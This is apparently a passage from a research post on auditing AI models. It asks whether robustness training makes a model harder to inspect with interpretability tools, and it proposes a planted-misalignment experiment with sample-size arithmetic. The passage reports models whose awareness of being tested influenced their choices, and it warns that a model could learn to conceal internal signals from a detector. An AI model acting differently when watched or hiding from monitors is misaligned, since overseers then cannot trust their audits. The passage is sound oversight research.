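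All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, so the analysis partly examined a related model, and later training could have changed the internals. The white-box section of the system card does not compare the model before and after robustness training, and the card's table of contents lists no such comparison elsewhere. A separate chapter reports the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Without matched versions of the model, these results can't show whether resistance to attack made it easier or harder to inspect.

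Anthropic does compare successive models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators with interpretability tools found strong signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and 35% of Mythos 5.1's, that awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices. But the two models may differ in many ways besides robustness, and the higher figure could mean that the newer model was more aware of tests or that its awareness was easier to detect.

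Natural language autoencoders would also need careful handling when comparing a model before and after hardening. Both halves of an autoencoder start as copies of the model it explains, so each version of the model would normally have its own autoencoder, and a difference in the descriptions could come from the autoencoders rather than the model. Reconstruction accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose between autoencoders. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, in experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder that began with implausible descriptions reached nearly the same accuracy as others, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

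Planting a known problem in the model would give a clearer test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and auditors with natural language autoencoders did better than those without them. A developer could harden one copy of such a model, give another the same amount of ordinary training, and check that both still have the planted problem. If auditors then found the problem less often in the hardened copy, that would be direct evidence that hardening had made it harder to find.

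The test would need many attempts. Suppose auditors succeed 30% of the time on the ordinary copy and 20% of the time on the hardened one. With 50 independent attempts on each, the ten-point difference has a standard error of almost nine points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 attempts on each, the standard error falls to three points. Automated auditors make this many attempts practical, but the developer should keep the auditors' findings out of the model's training. Unlike robustness training, which disturbs a model's inputs or activations, training against a detector that reads the model's internals may teach the model to conceal what the detector looks for.
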